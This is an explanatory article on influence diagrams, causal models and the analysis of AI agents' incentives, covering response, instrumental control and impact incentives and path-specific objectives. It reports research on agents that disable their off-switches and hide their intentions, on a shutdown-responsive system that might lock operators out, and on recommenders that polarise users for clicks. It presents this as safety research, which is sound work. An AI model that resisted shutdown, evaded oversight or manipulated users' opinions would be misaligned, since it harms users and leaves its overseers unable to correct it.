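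Remembering an earlier decision can matter when the diagram is not soluble. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which one decision-maker sees a coin and a second sees only the first one's choice. The utility is 1 if the second choice matches the coin. They can guarantee this if the first copies the coin and the second copies the first. Without the information link from the first decision to the second, the best expected utility is 0.5. No earlier criterion could determine whether that link was useful.

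In 2020, Lee and Bareinboim published a test that proves some observations useless in insoluble diagrams, but nobody knew whether it identified all the useless ones. Carey and colleagues proved that one of the test's several conditions is necessary, in the sense that if no observation in a diagram can meet it, and the simpler tests rule nothing out, then any observation in the diagram can be valuable.

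They could not prove the same for the remaining conditions, because decisions can covertly encode information. A proof that an observation is valuable must rule out every other way for the decision-maker to get the same information. In one of their examples, two other decisions can encode the missing value in whether they match, while still serving their original purposes. As of July 2024, finding a complete criterion for insoluble diagrams was an open problem.

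These theorems show whether information can be valuable, but not how valuable. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies the largest factor by which extra information can multiply the best expected payoff, over all possible non-negative payoffs. It uses decision trees rather than influence diagrams. For a buyer who cannot tell a good car from a lemon, the factor is 2, so a perfect inspection can at most double her best expected payoff. For perfect information the factor is always a whole number if the decision-maker forgets nothing, but computing it is NP-complete. Computing the corresponding factor for restoring a forgetful decision-maker's memory is harder still, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

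## When the arrows stand for causes

An ordinary influence diagram is only partly causal, because the arrows between its chance nodes need not stand for causes. The drilling company can choose well without knowing whether those arrows do. But anyone who asks what would happen if they changed an uncertain quantity, such as the report, needs to know which arrows stand for causes.

### The tank and the gauge

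Shachter illustrates the difference with a mission that requires a full fuel tank and a gauge that indicates whether the tank is full. An analyst could draw either of two networks:

Gauge ← Tank → Mission

Gauge → Tank → Mission

The two networks join the same pairs of nodes and neither has a collider, so they can represent exactly the same probabilities. Suppose the tank is full with probability 0.5 and the gauge is right nine times in ten. When the gauge reads "full", both networks give a probability of 0.9 that the tank is full.

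Now suppose that someone can set the gauge by hand. The analyst turns Gauge into a decision node and deletes any arrows into it. In the first network, this removes the link between the gauge and the tank, so the probability of a full tank stays at 0.5 whatever the gauge reads. In the second, the arrow from Gauge to Tank remains, so setting the gauge to "full" appears to raise the probability to 0.9, even though moving the needle adds no fuel.

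Shachter calls a network causal if this operation produces a valid influence diagram for any chance nodes that the decision-maker might control. Of the two networks, only the first is causal in this sense. The causal network cannot be identified from the readings of gauges that nobody has tampered with.

### Howard canonical form

Howard came to causes through the value of information. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) explains that he developed his canonical form to help calculate that value. The form moves all the uncertainty out of anything a decision affects, such as the encephalitis patient's recovery.

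Suppose that a patient with the disease recovers with probability 0.7 if she takes the drug and 0.2 if she does not. In an ordinary diagram, Recovery is a chance node with an arrow from Treatment and these two probabilities. To rewrite it, the analyst adds a chance node for the kind of patient she is. Recovery then follows exactly from her kind and her treatment:

| Kind of patient | If treated | If untreated |
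|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | Recovers | Recovers |
| Helped by the drug | Recovers | Does not recover |
| Harmed by the drug | Does not recover | Recovers |
| Never recovers | Does not recover | Does not recover |

Her choice does not affect which kind she is, so she can ask what it would be worth to find out. Nobody can observe her kind directly, but a test might give evidence about it. Heckerman and Shachter's example is a test of how susceptible a smoker's lungs are to cancer.

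The new node usually requires more numbers. Two probabilities were enough to describe the patient's recovery before, but the four kinds require three. The drilling diagram doesn't need to be rewritten, because Drill affects only Earnings, and Drill and Oil already determine Earnings exactly.

### Causes relative to a decision

Heckerman and Shachter turned this way of thinking into a definition of cause. They began with the statistician Leonard Savage's account of a decision, in which the act chosen and the state of the world together determine every consequence. They called a quantity responsive to a decision if different acts would give it different values in at least one possible state of the world.

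They then ask whether the decision affects *X* only by way of some other quantities *Y*. *X* is unresponsive to the decision "in states limited by *Y*" if, for every possible state *s* and any two acts *d₁* and *d₂*,

Y(s, d₁) = Y(s, d₂) ⇒ X(s, d₁) = X(s, d₂)

In words, if switching acts would leave *Y* the same, it would also leave *X* the same. A set of quantities *C* causes *X* with respect to the decision if this condition holds with *C* in place of *Y* but fails if anything is removed from *C*.

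For example, suppose a doctor recommends a treatment and the patient decides whether to take it. If the recommendation can affect her cure only by changing whether she takes the treatment, then taking it is a cause of the cure with respect to the recommendation.

Ordinary influence diagrams can misrepresent such causes in two ways. They may include an arrow where there is no direct cause. For example, if a gene affects both how the patient reacts to advice and how she reacts to the treatment, the recommendation can carry information about her cure even after we know whether she took the treatment. A diagram without the gene then needs an arrow from the recommendation to the cure. A diagram may also lack an arrow where there is a cause. Someone who bets on a fair coin wins with probability one half whichever side she picks, so the diagram needs no arrow from her bet to winning. Yet for any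 given toss, her bet determines whether she wins. Heckerman and Shachter had identified both problems in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), where they also used the term "causal influence diagram".

Under their definition, a claim about causes is always relative to a set of decisions. Someone could believe that gender causes breast cancer with respect to genetic surgery at conception, but not with respect to a sex-change operation at birth. The definition also implies that only a decision itself and the quantities it can affect can be causes with respect to that decision. Oil is therefore not a cause of Earnings with respect to Drill. The company could call it a cause only by imagining another decision that could put oil in the ground.

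### Pearl's structural models

Pearl's structural causal models allow interventions on any quantity, whether or not anyone could carry them out. Each quantity has a function that gives its value from its parents and a random term for everything the model leaves out:

xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, εᵢ)

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves every other function unchanged. Setting the gauge replaces the gauge's function, but the tank's function does not take the gauge as an input, so the tank stays as it was. A "soft" intervention replaces the function with another function instead of a constant, as when the drilling company chose how its report would depend on the oil.

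We can also use these models to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose that the patient took the drug and recovered, and we want to know whether she would have recovered without it. Her recovery shows that she is one of two kinds of patient, those who recover either way and those who recover only with the drug. We keep her kind fixed, change the treatment and work out the result. The answer is the probability that she is the first kind, given that she is one of the two.

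Heckerman and Shachter answer the same question by drawing a second copy of the decisions and everything that responds to them, with both copies sharing the quantities that the decisions cannot affect. They prove that any structural model can be written as an influence diagram in canonical form, and argue that the reverse conversion also works, though it may require adding hidden common causes. In one medical example, the canonical form requires 13 probabilities, while Pearl's model requires 31.

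They also criticise Pearl for treating interventions as a basic idea that needs no definition. Suppose we want to know whether wealth makes a person happy, and we give him a large sum that he knows is stolen. This is an intervention on wealth alone only if he does not care where the money came from. We therefore have to know something about causes before we can recognise an intervention.

### Dawid's case against counterfactuals

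The statistician Philip Dawid represents interventions with extra decision nodes. In the gauge example, he would add a node *F* that says whether someone sets the gauge to "full", sets it to "empty" or leaves it alone. This is enough to distinguish the two networks:

F → Gauge ← Tank → Mission

F → Gauge → Tank → Mission

The gauge is now a collider in the first network, so *F* is independent of the tank. In the second, *F* can affect the tank. All the causal content is in such independence statements, which compare what happens when a quantity is left alone with what happens when someone sets it. Dawid (2020) stresses in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* that the directions of the other arrows imply nothing more about causes.

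Dawid's first reason for avoiding counterfactuals is that people can make decisions without them. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), he considers whether to take aspirin for a headache. To decide, he needs one probability distribution for how long the headache will last if he takes the aspirin and another if he does not. He calls these distributions hypothetical rather than counterfactual because he has not yet chosen, so neither option contradicts a known fact.

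His second reason is that data can leave the answers to counterfactual questions undetermined. Two very different sets of probabilities fit the patient's 0.7 and 0.2:

| Kind of patient | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 0.2 | 0 |
| Helped by the drug | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Harmed by the drug | 0 | 0.2 |
| Never recovers | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A treated patient who recovered would have had a 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%, chance of recovering without the drug under the first set, and no chance under the second. A trial that only compares recovery rates cannot show which set is correct, however large it is, because nobody is both treated and untreated at once. Such a trial cannot determine the value of clairvoyance either, because a patient who knew her kind could recover with probability 0.7 under the first set and 0.9 under the second.

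Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, replies that Dawid's approach excludes too much because it cannot address what caused a particular outcome, which treatment suits a particular person, or much of mediation, the study of the route by which one thing affects another. Pearl also argues that an analyst must know what causes what before deciding which independence statements to make about interventions. People can judge that the moon causes tides without imagining an intervention on the moon.

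Dawid accepts part of this. In 2014 he wrote that counterfactual reasoning seems unavoidable when a court must decide what caused an injury, but that people had underestimated how hard such cases are to model. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality: Response to Pearl* (2022), he adds that he and Pearl essentially agree about where to start, since Pearl's graphs are Dawid's with the intervention nodes left out. Dawid prefers to draw these nodes so that people will examine the assumptions. He also questions the assumption that the random terms, and only those, would have stayed the same if events had gone differently.

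In a comment on Dawid's paper, Shpitser (2022) objects that many studies aim to establish a scientific relationship, not to help with a decision, but he likes that Dawid can limit interventions to some of the quantities. *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) argues that ordinary probability can answer any causal question if the model includes the probability of everything relevant.

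Dawid is right that the patient can choose her treatment without counterfactuals. But someone studying an artificial agent may ask, for example, whether a program gains clicks by changing its users' opinions. This is a question about mediation, and counterfactuals are the usual way to make it precise.

### Structural causal influence models

Everitt and colleagues' structural causal influence model combines Pearl's functions with the nodes of an influence diagram. Every node except the decisions has a function and an independent random term. A decision has no function until the agent chooses a policy, though it may have a random term so that the policy can be random. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Dawid, who called such a model a "functional influence diagram" in 2002.

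One of their examples is a program that recommends posts. The version here has invented numbers, with clicks counted per ten posts:

| Node | Kind | Parents | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | Chance | None | Indifferent 0.3, moderate 0.5, polarised 0.2 |
| Profile | Chance | Original opinion | Always records the original opinion correctly |
| Posts | Decision | Profile | Political or apolitical |
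| Later opinion | Chance | Original opinion, Posts | Same as the original, except that political posts polarise a moderate user with probability 0.5 |
| Clicks | Utility | Posts, Later opinion | 6 for apolitical posts. For political posts, 2 if indifferent, 5 if moderate, 9 if polarised |

The random term for Later opinion determines whether a moderate user is persuadable. The best policy is to show apolitical posts to indifferent users and political posts to everyone else. Moderate users then click 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 times on average, compared with 6 times for apolitical posts. The average over all users is 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.1.

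Choosing this policy gives Posts a function too. The model is now an ordinary structural causal model, in which the random terms determine the value of every variable. We can therefore intervene on any variable, including Posts, and work out what would follow.

To find out how much the program gains by changing opinions, we need a nested counterfactual, which uses the answer to one "what if" question in another. For example, the program shows political posts to a persuadable moderate user, who becomes polarised and clicks 9 times. We first ask what her opinion would have been if she had seen apolitical posts, and find that she would have stayed moderate. We then ask how many times she would have clicked on the political posts she actually saw if she had held that moderate opinion, and find that she would have clicked 5 times.

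For moderate users who are not persuadable, the answer is also 5, the number of times they actually click. The average for all moderate users therefore falls from 7 to 5 when the posts cannot change their opinions. Since apolitical posts would get 6 clicks, showing political posts to moderate users gets more clicks only because it polarises some of them.

We can calculate this average from the probabilities in the table, so Dawid's objection about undetermined answers does not affect it. The objection would matter if the posts also changed a third quantity, such as the user's mood, that directly affected both her opinion and her clicks. The nested counterfactual would then combine her mood after one kind of post with her mood after the other, and no experiment can observe both in the same user.

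### Causes upstream of the decision

Which arrows stand for causes also matters in the part of the diagram that comes before the program's choice. Original opinion and Profile always agree, so an analyst could reverse the arrow between them without changing any joint probability. The best policy would be the same, and the program would still get 7.1 clicks.

The two diagrams imply different results if a user's original opinion changed. With the arrow from Original opinion to Profile, making an indifferent user moderate would change her profile, and the program would show her political posts. With the arrow reversed, her profile would stay the same and so would the posts. We need to know which arrow is causal to tell whether the program responds to people's opinions or only to a record that happens to match them.

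Canonical form does not settle this, because the program's choice affects neither the original opinion nor the profile. The arrow between them therefore has to show only that they are dependent. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, a shorter paper by Heckerman and Shachter, presents this as an advantage, since a decision-maker may not need a causal explanation for every dependence. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) notes that Heckerman and Shachter's test of whether a diagram is causal enough essentially requires only that anything a decision affects be downstream of that decision.

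That is enough to choose the posts, but not to predict how the program would react to a change in its users. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that the arrows represent causes on both sides of the decision. Heckerman and Shachter's term "responsiveness" can be confused with a response incentive. Responsiveness is about whether a decision affects a quantity, while a response incentive is about whether the quantity affects the decision.

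### Deriving the utility nodes

Causal structure may also help an analyst decide which utility nodes to draw. In July 2026, Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposed a rule for this. He defines the value of *x* given *y* as what *x* adds once *y* is already present:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

His condition is that, once we know a quantity's direct effects, its value depends on nothing else, except possibly its causes. For example, an antibiotic may relieve symptoms but also cause an adverse reaction, which is more likely in patients with a certain risk factor. If we know whether the patient's symptoms improved and whether she had the reaction, the risk factor should make no difference to the value of giving her the drug. It still matters before treatment, because it changes the probability of the reaction.

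The analyst builds the diagram from a causal graph and a list of the quantities that have value in themselves. She draws a utility node for each quantity, with arrows from that quantity and its direct effects, and adds up their utilities. In Vassend's example, relief and the adverse reaction both affect the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare, and the stay also affects welfare. If all four have value in themselves, the diagram has four utility nodes. The one for relief has arrows from relief, length of stay and welfare.

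The graph must include every shared effect of any two quantities in it. Someone may think that the value of orange juice is unrelated to her medication, until she learns that together they cause a nasty side effect. She would then have to add the side effect to the graph, but would need to revise only the values of its direct causes.

Vassend derives the condition from assumptions about how a reasonable person should value things, including that an intervention's value depends only on its effects. The analyst has to list what the person values, because the procedure does not identify it. The condition need not hold for the recommender, because its utility is whatever its designers choose to reward.

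## Finding an artificial agent's incentives in its diagram

A decision analyst uses an influence diagram to find the best policy for her client to follow. The designers of an artificial agent, such as a recommender that chooses posts, leave that search to training and can use the diagram to predict what the trained program will do. They assume that training will find a policy that does well on the agent's objective, and work out what all such policies have in common. If all of them polarise users, the designers have found a problem with the objective before deploying the program.

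An incentive in this sense depends on both the objective and the environment, so an analyst can identify it without assuming that the program wants anything or knowing how it works inside. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, assume only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals, and they expect the resulting predictions to be imperfect. The same reasoning applies to people, but Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, thinks it may suit AI systems better because their developers train them on an explicit objective.

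### Origins at DeepMind and Oxford

On 25 January 2019, Tom Everitt of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave a talk in Cambridge about reading a machine learning system's incentives directly from an influence diagram (Everitt 2019, *Observation and Intervention Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams*). That year he and Ryan Carey also discussed Pearl's causal models at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Carey recalls that the models seemed potentially relevant to problems in AI safety.

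In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) defined an agent as having an "observation incentive" for a quantity with a positive value of information and an "intervention incentive" for one with a positive value of control. Carey and colleagues objected that these definitions apply even when the agent cannot observe or influence the quantity. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, so it has an intervention incentive for the resignation even when no move could cause it. A pilot whose altitude sensors have failed for good still has an observation incentive for the altitude.

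They therefore proposed two narrower concepts, the response incentive and the control incentive, which account for what the agent can see and do. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues renamed the control incentive the instrumental control incentive and returned to the classical names for the two older concepts.

### Response incentives

Suppose the agent has settled on a policy, and someone then changes a quantity *X*. The policy responds to *X* if the change can alter the agent's choice. In a structural causal influence model, let D(ε) be the choice when the random terms have the values ε, and let Dₓ(ε) be the choice with the same random terms after someone sets *X* to *x*. The policy responds to *X* if

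Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε)

for some *x* and some ε. There is a response incentive on *X* if every optimal policy responds to it.

The agent cannot revise its policy to allow for the change. If a rival forges a positive seismic report, the drilling company will drill, because its best policy is to drill after a positive report. It would ignore the report if it knew about the forgery, but the definition assumes it does not. Oil has a response incentive too, although the company does not see the oil before it chooses, because putting oil under a dry site can turn a negative report into a positive one and lead the company to drill.

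A diagram permits a response incentive on *X* if some choice of functions and probabilities would produce one. Everitt and colleagues proved that this is the case exactly when there is a directed path from *X* to the decision in the diagram's minimal reduction, which is the diagram with its useless information links removed.

If there is no such path, the agent has an optimal policy that uses only its requisite observations, and under that policy changing *X* cannot affect the decision. This rules out the incentive, which requires every optimal policy to respond to *X*. If there is such a path, the proof constructs a model in which the path carries information that every optimal policy must use, so every optimal policy responds to changes in *X*.

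### Predicting students' grades

A university wants a program to predict the grades that applicants would get if it admitted them. The program sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its designers reward it for accuracy. In this hypothetical population, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of her education, and her education affects her grade:

Race → High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy ← Prediction

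Information links also run from High school and Gender to Prediction. Gender has no other arrows because the example assumes it does not affect grades.

Given the high school, gender gives the program no further information about the grade, so the minimal reduction removes the link from Gender and keeps the one from High school. A directed path still runs from Race through High school to Prediction, so the diagram permits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

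This matters for a standard of fairness that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute if changing that attribute would not change the decision, given what is known about the person. In symbols, for an applicant with attribute *a* and observations pa_D,

P(D_a′ = d | pa_D, a) = P(D = d | pa_D, a)

for every decision *d* and every alternative attribute *a′*. The change carries through to whatever the attribute affects, so an applicant of a different race might have attended a different school. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on it.

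Unfairness is possible under a weaker condition, because it requires only a directed path from the attribute to the decision in the original diagram. The grade predictor could treat men and women differently because gender is one of its inputs, but doing so would not make it more accurate. With race, the pursuit of accuracy can itself produce unfairness. The program's predictions can depend on an applicant's race even though it never sees it. Race has no value of information here, because the school already supplies everything that race could reveal about the grade.

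Carey suggests removing the program's access to the high school, which removes the incentive. In this small example, the high school is also the program's only useful input, so without it the program can do no better than make the same prediction for everyone. If the university gave the program an entrance exam result instead, race could affect the prediction through school, education and the exam, and the diagram would permit the incentive again.

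The university may also decide that some paths are acceptable. Carey cites a dispute about admissions at Berkeley, where women's applications failed more often than men's because women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. This counts as counterfactual unfairness, but Silvia Chiappa argues that the college did not act unfairly. A response incentive does not distinguish between paths, so it cannot settle such a dispute. In 2022, Ashurst and colleagues developed a criterion that applies to particular paths.

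In other applications, the designers want a response incentive. For example, an AI system has to respond to a shutdown command in order to obey it. But the definition requires only that the command change the system's choice, so a system that responded by locking its operators out would also meet it.

### Instrumental control incentives

A simpler version of the earlier recommender has one kind of user instead of three, and every user starts with a moderate opinion. It shows each user a single post, and its designers reward it for clicks. A calm post leaves the user's opinion moderate and gets clicks at a rate of 0.5. A provocative post polarises her opinion and gets clicks at a rate of 0.8. If her opinion had stayed moderate, the provocative post would have got clicks at a rate of only 0.4.

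| Post | Opinion when the user decides whether to click | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Moderate | 0.5 |
| Provocative | Polarised | 0.8 |
| Provocative | Moderate, as after a calm post | 0.4 |

The best policy is to show the provocative post. To find out how much of its success comes from changing opinions, we keep the provocative post but give the user the opinion she would have had after the calm one. The click rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4. This drop of 0.4 is larger than the 0.3 that the program gains by choosing the provocative post over the calm one, because a user whose opinion stays moderate is less likely to click on the provocative post. The program's only reason to show it is therefore that it polarises the user.

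The general definition uses the same nested counterfactual. Let X_d be the value that *X* would have if the agent chose *d*. Let U_{X_d} be the utility if *X* had that value while the agent's actual choice stayed the same. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy π*,

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa_D]

for some alternative choice *d* and some observations pa_D that can occur. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain this by imagining that the agent makes its decision in two copies. One copy affects the world only through *X*, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if the copy that works through *X* makes a difference to the utility.

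A diagram permits this incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through *X*. If no path runs from the decision to *X*, then *X* has the same value whatever the agent chooses. If no path runs from *X* to a utility node, changing *X* does not change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal. To show that such a path is sufficient, Everitt and colleagues let the agent choose 0 or 1 and have every node on the path copy that value, including the utility node. The best choice is 1, which earns 1. If *X* instead had the value it would take after a choice of 0, the agent would earn 0.

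The drilling company shows why the path must start at the decision. Control of the oil would be worth 77 to a company that has the report, but drilling does not change whether there is oil underground. There is therefore no instrumental control incentive on oil. The same holds for the report, which arrives before the company chooses. Adding the two opinions from the larger recommender gives:

| Quantity | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
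|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Original opinion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Later opinion | No | Yes | Yes |

The definition requires only a difference, so it also covers influence that lowers the agent's utility. Suppose the provocative post got 0.8 but would have got 0.9 if opinions had stayed moderate. There would still be an instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though polarising users reduces clicks.

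Definitions of intent are stricter. Carey adds "subtractive intent" to earlier definitions by Halpern, Kleiman-Weiner and others. Under this definition, the recommender intends to influence opinion if the provocative post would do no better than the calm one without its effect on opinion. With the original numbers, the provocative post would get 0.4 and the calm one 0.5, so the program counts as intending to influence opinion. If the provocative post got 0.6 from moderate users instead, the program would not count as intending this, although polarising them would still add 0.2. Carey proved that the graphical test for intent is the same as the one for instrumental control incentives, so distinguishing the two requires the numbers.

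### Side effects

A program can also change people's opinions even when the change doesn't help it meet its objective. Suppose users would click on the provocative post at a rate of 0.8 whether or not it polarised them. The program then has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, but its best policy is still to show the provocative post, which polarises every user.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman pressed this point in *Counterfactual control incentives*. Everitt's group agreed that an agent may influence a quantity as a side effect of pursuing its objective, and added "instrumental" to the concept's name to distinguish this from influence that serves the objective. Armstrong replied that the danger went further, because if the quantity carries information about something the agent is rewarded for, the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating that quantity.

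Carey later defined the impact incentive to cover side effects as well. It compares the agent's policy with a baseline policy π′ that the analyst chooses, such as always showing calm posts. She also chooses a measure of distance δ and a threshold *c*. There is an impact incentive on *X* if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(X_π, X_π′)] > c

where X_π and X_π′ are the values of *X* under the two policies, with the same random terms. In the recommender, δ could be 1 if the two opinions differ and 0 if they match. Every optimal policy polarises every user and the baseline polarises nobody, so the average distance is 1. If the analyst chose a baseline that already showed provocative posts, the distance would be 0. The result therefore depends on what she regards as normal.

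A diagram permits an impact incentive on *X* exactly when directed paths run from the decision both to *X* and to a utility node. These paths can be separate, so every variable that passes the instrumental test also passes this one, and others may too. If the decision cannot affect *X*, the distance is always zero. If it cannot affect any utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline. When both paths exist, Carey makes them copy the agent's choice, so the agent cannot obtain the utility without also changing *X*.

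### What the graph leaves open

All these tests can rule an incentive out, but none can confirm that one is present. When the graph permits an incentive, whether it exists depends on the numerical values in the model. The recommender whose users click at 0.8 whatever their opinions could have the same graph as the one that benefits from polarising them. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph permits it. He suggests that a proof might resemble an existing one for d-separation, which shows that when a graph allows quantities to be dependent, they nearly always are.

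A graph also does not show how strong an incentive is. A gap of 0.4 clicks and a gap of 0.0001 clicks both count, though only the larger would worry a designer. Measuring the gap is hard because the definitions of all three incentives compare what happens to a person with what would otherwise have happened to the same person at the same moment. The graphical tests do not need these measurements, but Carey concedes that estimating an incentive's strength from realistic data will require either extra assumptions about independence or new definitions that are easier to test.

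The definitions also concern optimal policies, which training may not produce. Everitt and colleagues list computing limits and the choice of learning algorithm among the other factors that affect behaviour. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt studied the effect of the algorithm on agents whose users sometimes interrupt them or override their actions. They drew a diagram for each algorithm to show which causal effects it takes into account. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, summarises this work.

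Evolutionary search accounts for every effect of a policy on the reward, so the diagrams implied that it would produce agents that disable their off-switch and hide what they are going to do. Q-learning trains a program to estimate the reward that will follow each action in each situation, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning updates these estimates as if nobody will interfere with the next action, so the diagrams implied that agents trained with it would do neither. Experiments in small simulated worlds agreed with these predictions. A diagram of only the environment and the reward would not have shown the difference between the two methods.

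When a diagram has several decisions, an incentive at one can depend on the policy at another. In one of Carey's examples, an agent sets two dials on a combination lock that opens at 9 and 9. If it sets the first dial to 9, there is an instrumental control incentive on the position of the second. If it sets the first to 8, that incentive disappears because the lock stays shut wherever the second dial is set. The analyst can treat the other decisions as chance nodes and apply the tests to one decision at a time. If the tests rule out an incentive, it is absent whatever the agent does at the other decisions.

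Finding the right incentives also depends on having the right graph. Suppose an agent sets *D* to 0 or 1, a variable *W* copies *D*, and the agent's utility is *W* + *D*. Another analyst might write the utility as 2*D* and leave out the arrow from *W* to the utility. Both diagrams give the same utility for every policy, and both meet Heckerman and Shachter's weaker standard for a causal diagram. Only the diagram with the arrow shows the instrumental control incentive on *W*.

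Sometimes two graphs of one system both seem reasonable. Carey describes an example that he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A Q-learning program's action changes the state of its environment, and the new state determines its reward. If the utility node is the reward, the program has an instrumental control incentive on the new state. But the part of the program that picks the action maximises only an estimate of the reward, which it calculates from the current state and the action. If the utility node is that estimate, the new state becomes a side effect and the instrumental incentive disappears. The program behaves identically whichever graph is used, and it may do just as much harm to the state.

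This is a serious objection to treating the absence of an instrumental control incentive as proof of safety. The impact incentive is still present in the changed graph, which is a reason to check for both incentives. Carey hopes researchers can find principled ways to decide which quantities count as decisions, but he acknowledges that existing proposals still depend on which quantities the analyst includes.

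Carey also says the tests are most useful when someone knows what affects what but does not know the numbers. Someone who knows less cannot draw the graph, while someone with plentiful experimental data may be able to measure a property such as fairness directly, without the graph. He argues that designers are often in a position to benefit from the tests, because much of the causal structure follows from their own choices about the agent and its objective. Even so, he reported in 2024 that only a handful of researchers had tried to use incentive concepts in practical experiments, and he suggested that one possible reason was the knowledge these concepts require.

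The argument about designers is strongest for the arrows into the decision and the utility node. The university chose what its program sees and what the program is rewarded for, so it knows both. Other arrows describe the world outside the program. Koen Holtman, in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, pointed out that the recommender diagram assumes a fairly accurate record of each user's original opinions. A real recommender has to infer opinions from many users' clicks, which makes it difficult to separate their original opinions from those its posts have changed. In the grade example, the missing arrow from Gender to Grade is a claim about students. If women got better grades than men from the same school, the link from Gender to Prediction would become requisite, and the diagram would then permit a response incentive on gender.

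## Changing the objective to remove an incentive

Once an analyst has found an unwanted path from a program's decision to its utility, she can try to redesign the objective so that the path disappears. In the simpler recommender, two paths lead from the post to the clicks:

Post → Clicks

Post → Opinion → Clicks

The designers want the program to earn clicks by choosing posts that people like, not by changing their opinions. They cannot stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can decide what to reward. Suppose they score each post by the rate at which users would click on it if their opinions had stayed as they were before they saw it:

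| Post | Actual click rate | Score with opinion held at its original state |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Provocative | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The best policy is now to show the calm post, which lowers the click rate from 0.8 to 0.5. In the diagram of the new objective, the utility depends on the post and the original opinion, so no path runs from the post through the later opinion to the utility. There is therefore no instrumental control incentive on opinion, whatever the numbers are. The designers also have to estimate the 0.4 from a model of how opinions affect clicks, because every user who sees the provocative post becomes polarised before she decides whether to click.

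This redesign removes the program's incentive to change users' opinions, but it does not prevent the program from changing them. If users would click on the provocative post just as often without being polarised, the post's score would stay at 0.8 and the program would continue to polarise everyone as a side effect.

The redesign can also fail if the diagram is wrong. Suppose the provocative post makes users angry as well as polarised, and anger alone raises the click rate of moderate users from 0.4 to 0.6. If the designers left anger out of the diagram, they would hold opinion fixed but let anger vary. The program would then choose the provocative post, with a click rate of 0.6 against 0.5 for the calm one, and would get clicks by upsetting people.

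### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this kind of redesign into a general method. It calls part of an agent's environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. Designers would struggle to write down which beliefs a recommender should encourage, and it may be unethical to try. If they remove the recommender's incentive to influence beliefs, they don't have to decide which ones it should encourage.

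A path-specific objective counts only the effects that reach the utility along approved paths. Let *Z* be the delicate state, *a* the action under consideration and *ā* a default action. The agent maximises

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where Z_ā is the value that *Z* would have had after the default action. The designers can estimate Z_ā by simulating a policy they trust, by using a rule for how *Z* usually changes, or by freezing *Z* at its present value, as in the redesigned recommender.

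In a small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. If the objective holds the person's position fixed, the agent gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path and earns 1. This agent still responds to changes it did not seek. When the researchers made a tenth of its actions random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path.

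Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks learned to predict what users would click on, and the simulation periodically replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so this selection favoured networks that made users' tastes more predictable. To remove this incentive, the researchers scored the networks with tastes held at a baseline. They kept users' loyalty to the platform as a legitimate target.

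Across 100 runs, all three ways of setting the baseline slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Even random recommendations caused some drift in tastes, and accurate ones caused more because they showed the same topics more often.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. As an example of instability, Farquhar and colleagues describe a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be content that would radicalise her. Nobody knows how to prove that a state is stable, although a single bad outcome can show that it is not.

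The objective is also hard to estimate. When an agent acts over several steps, its first action changes things that affect both the delicate state and the reward. A user's mood, for example, might affect both her opinion and her clicks. Experiments alone therefore cannot determine the objective. Designers can compute it in a simulator, but for real users they need further assumptions. They also have to measure beliefs or tastes and decide which ones count as delicate.

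### Tampering with the reward

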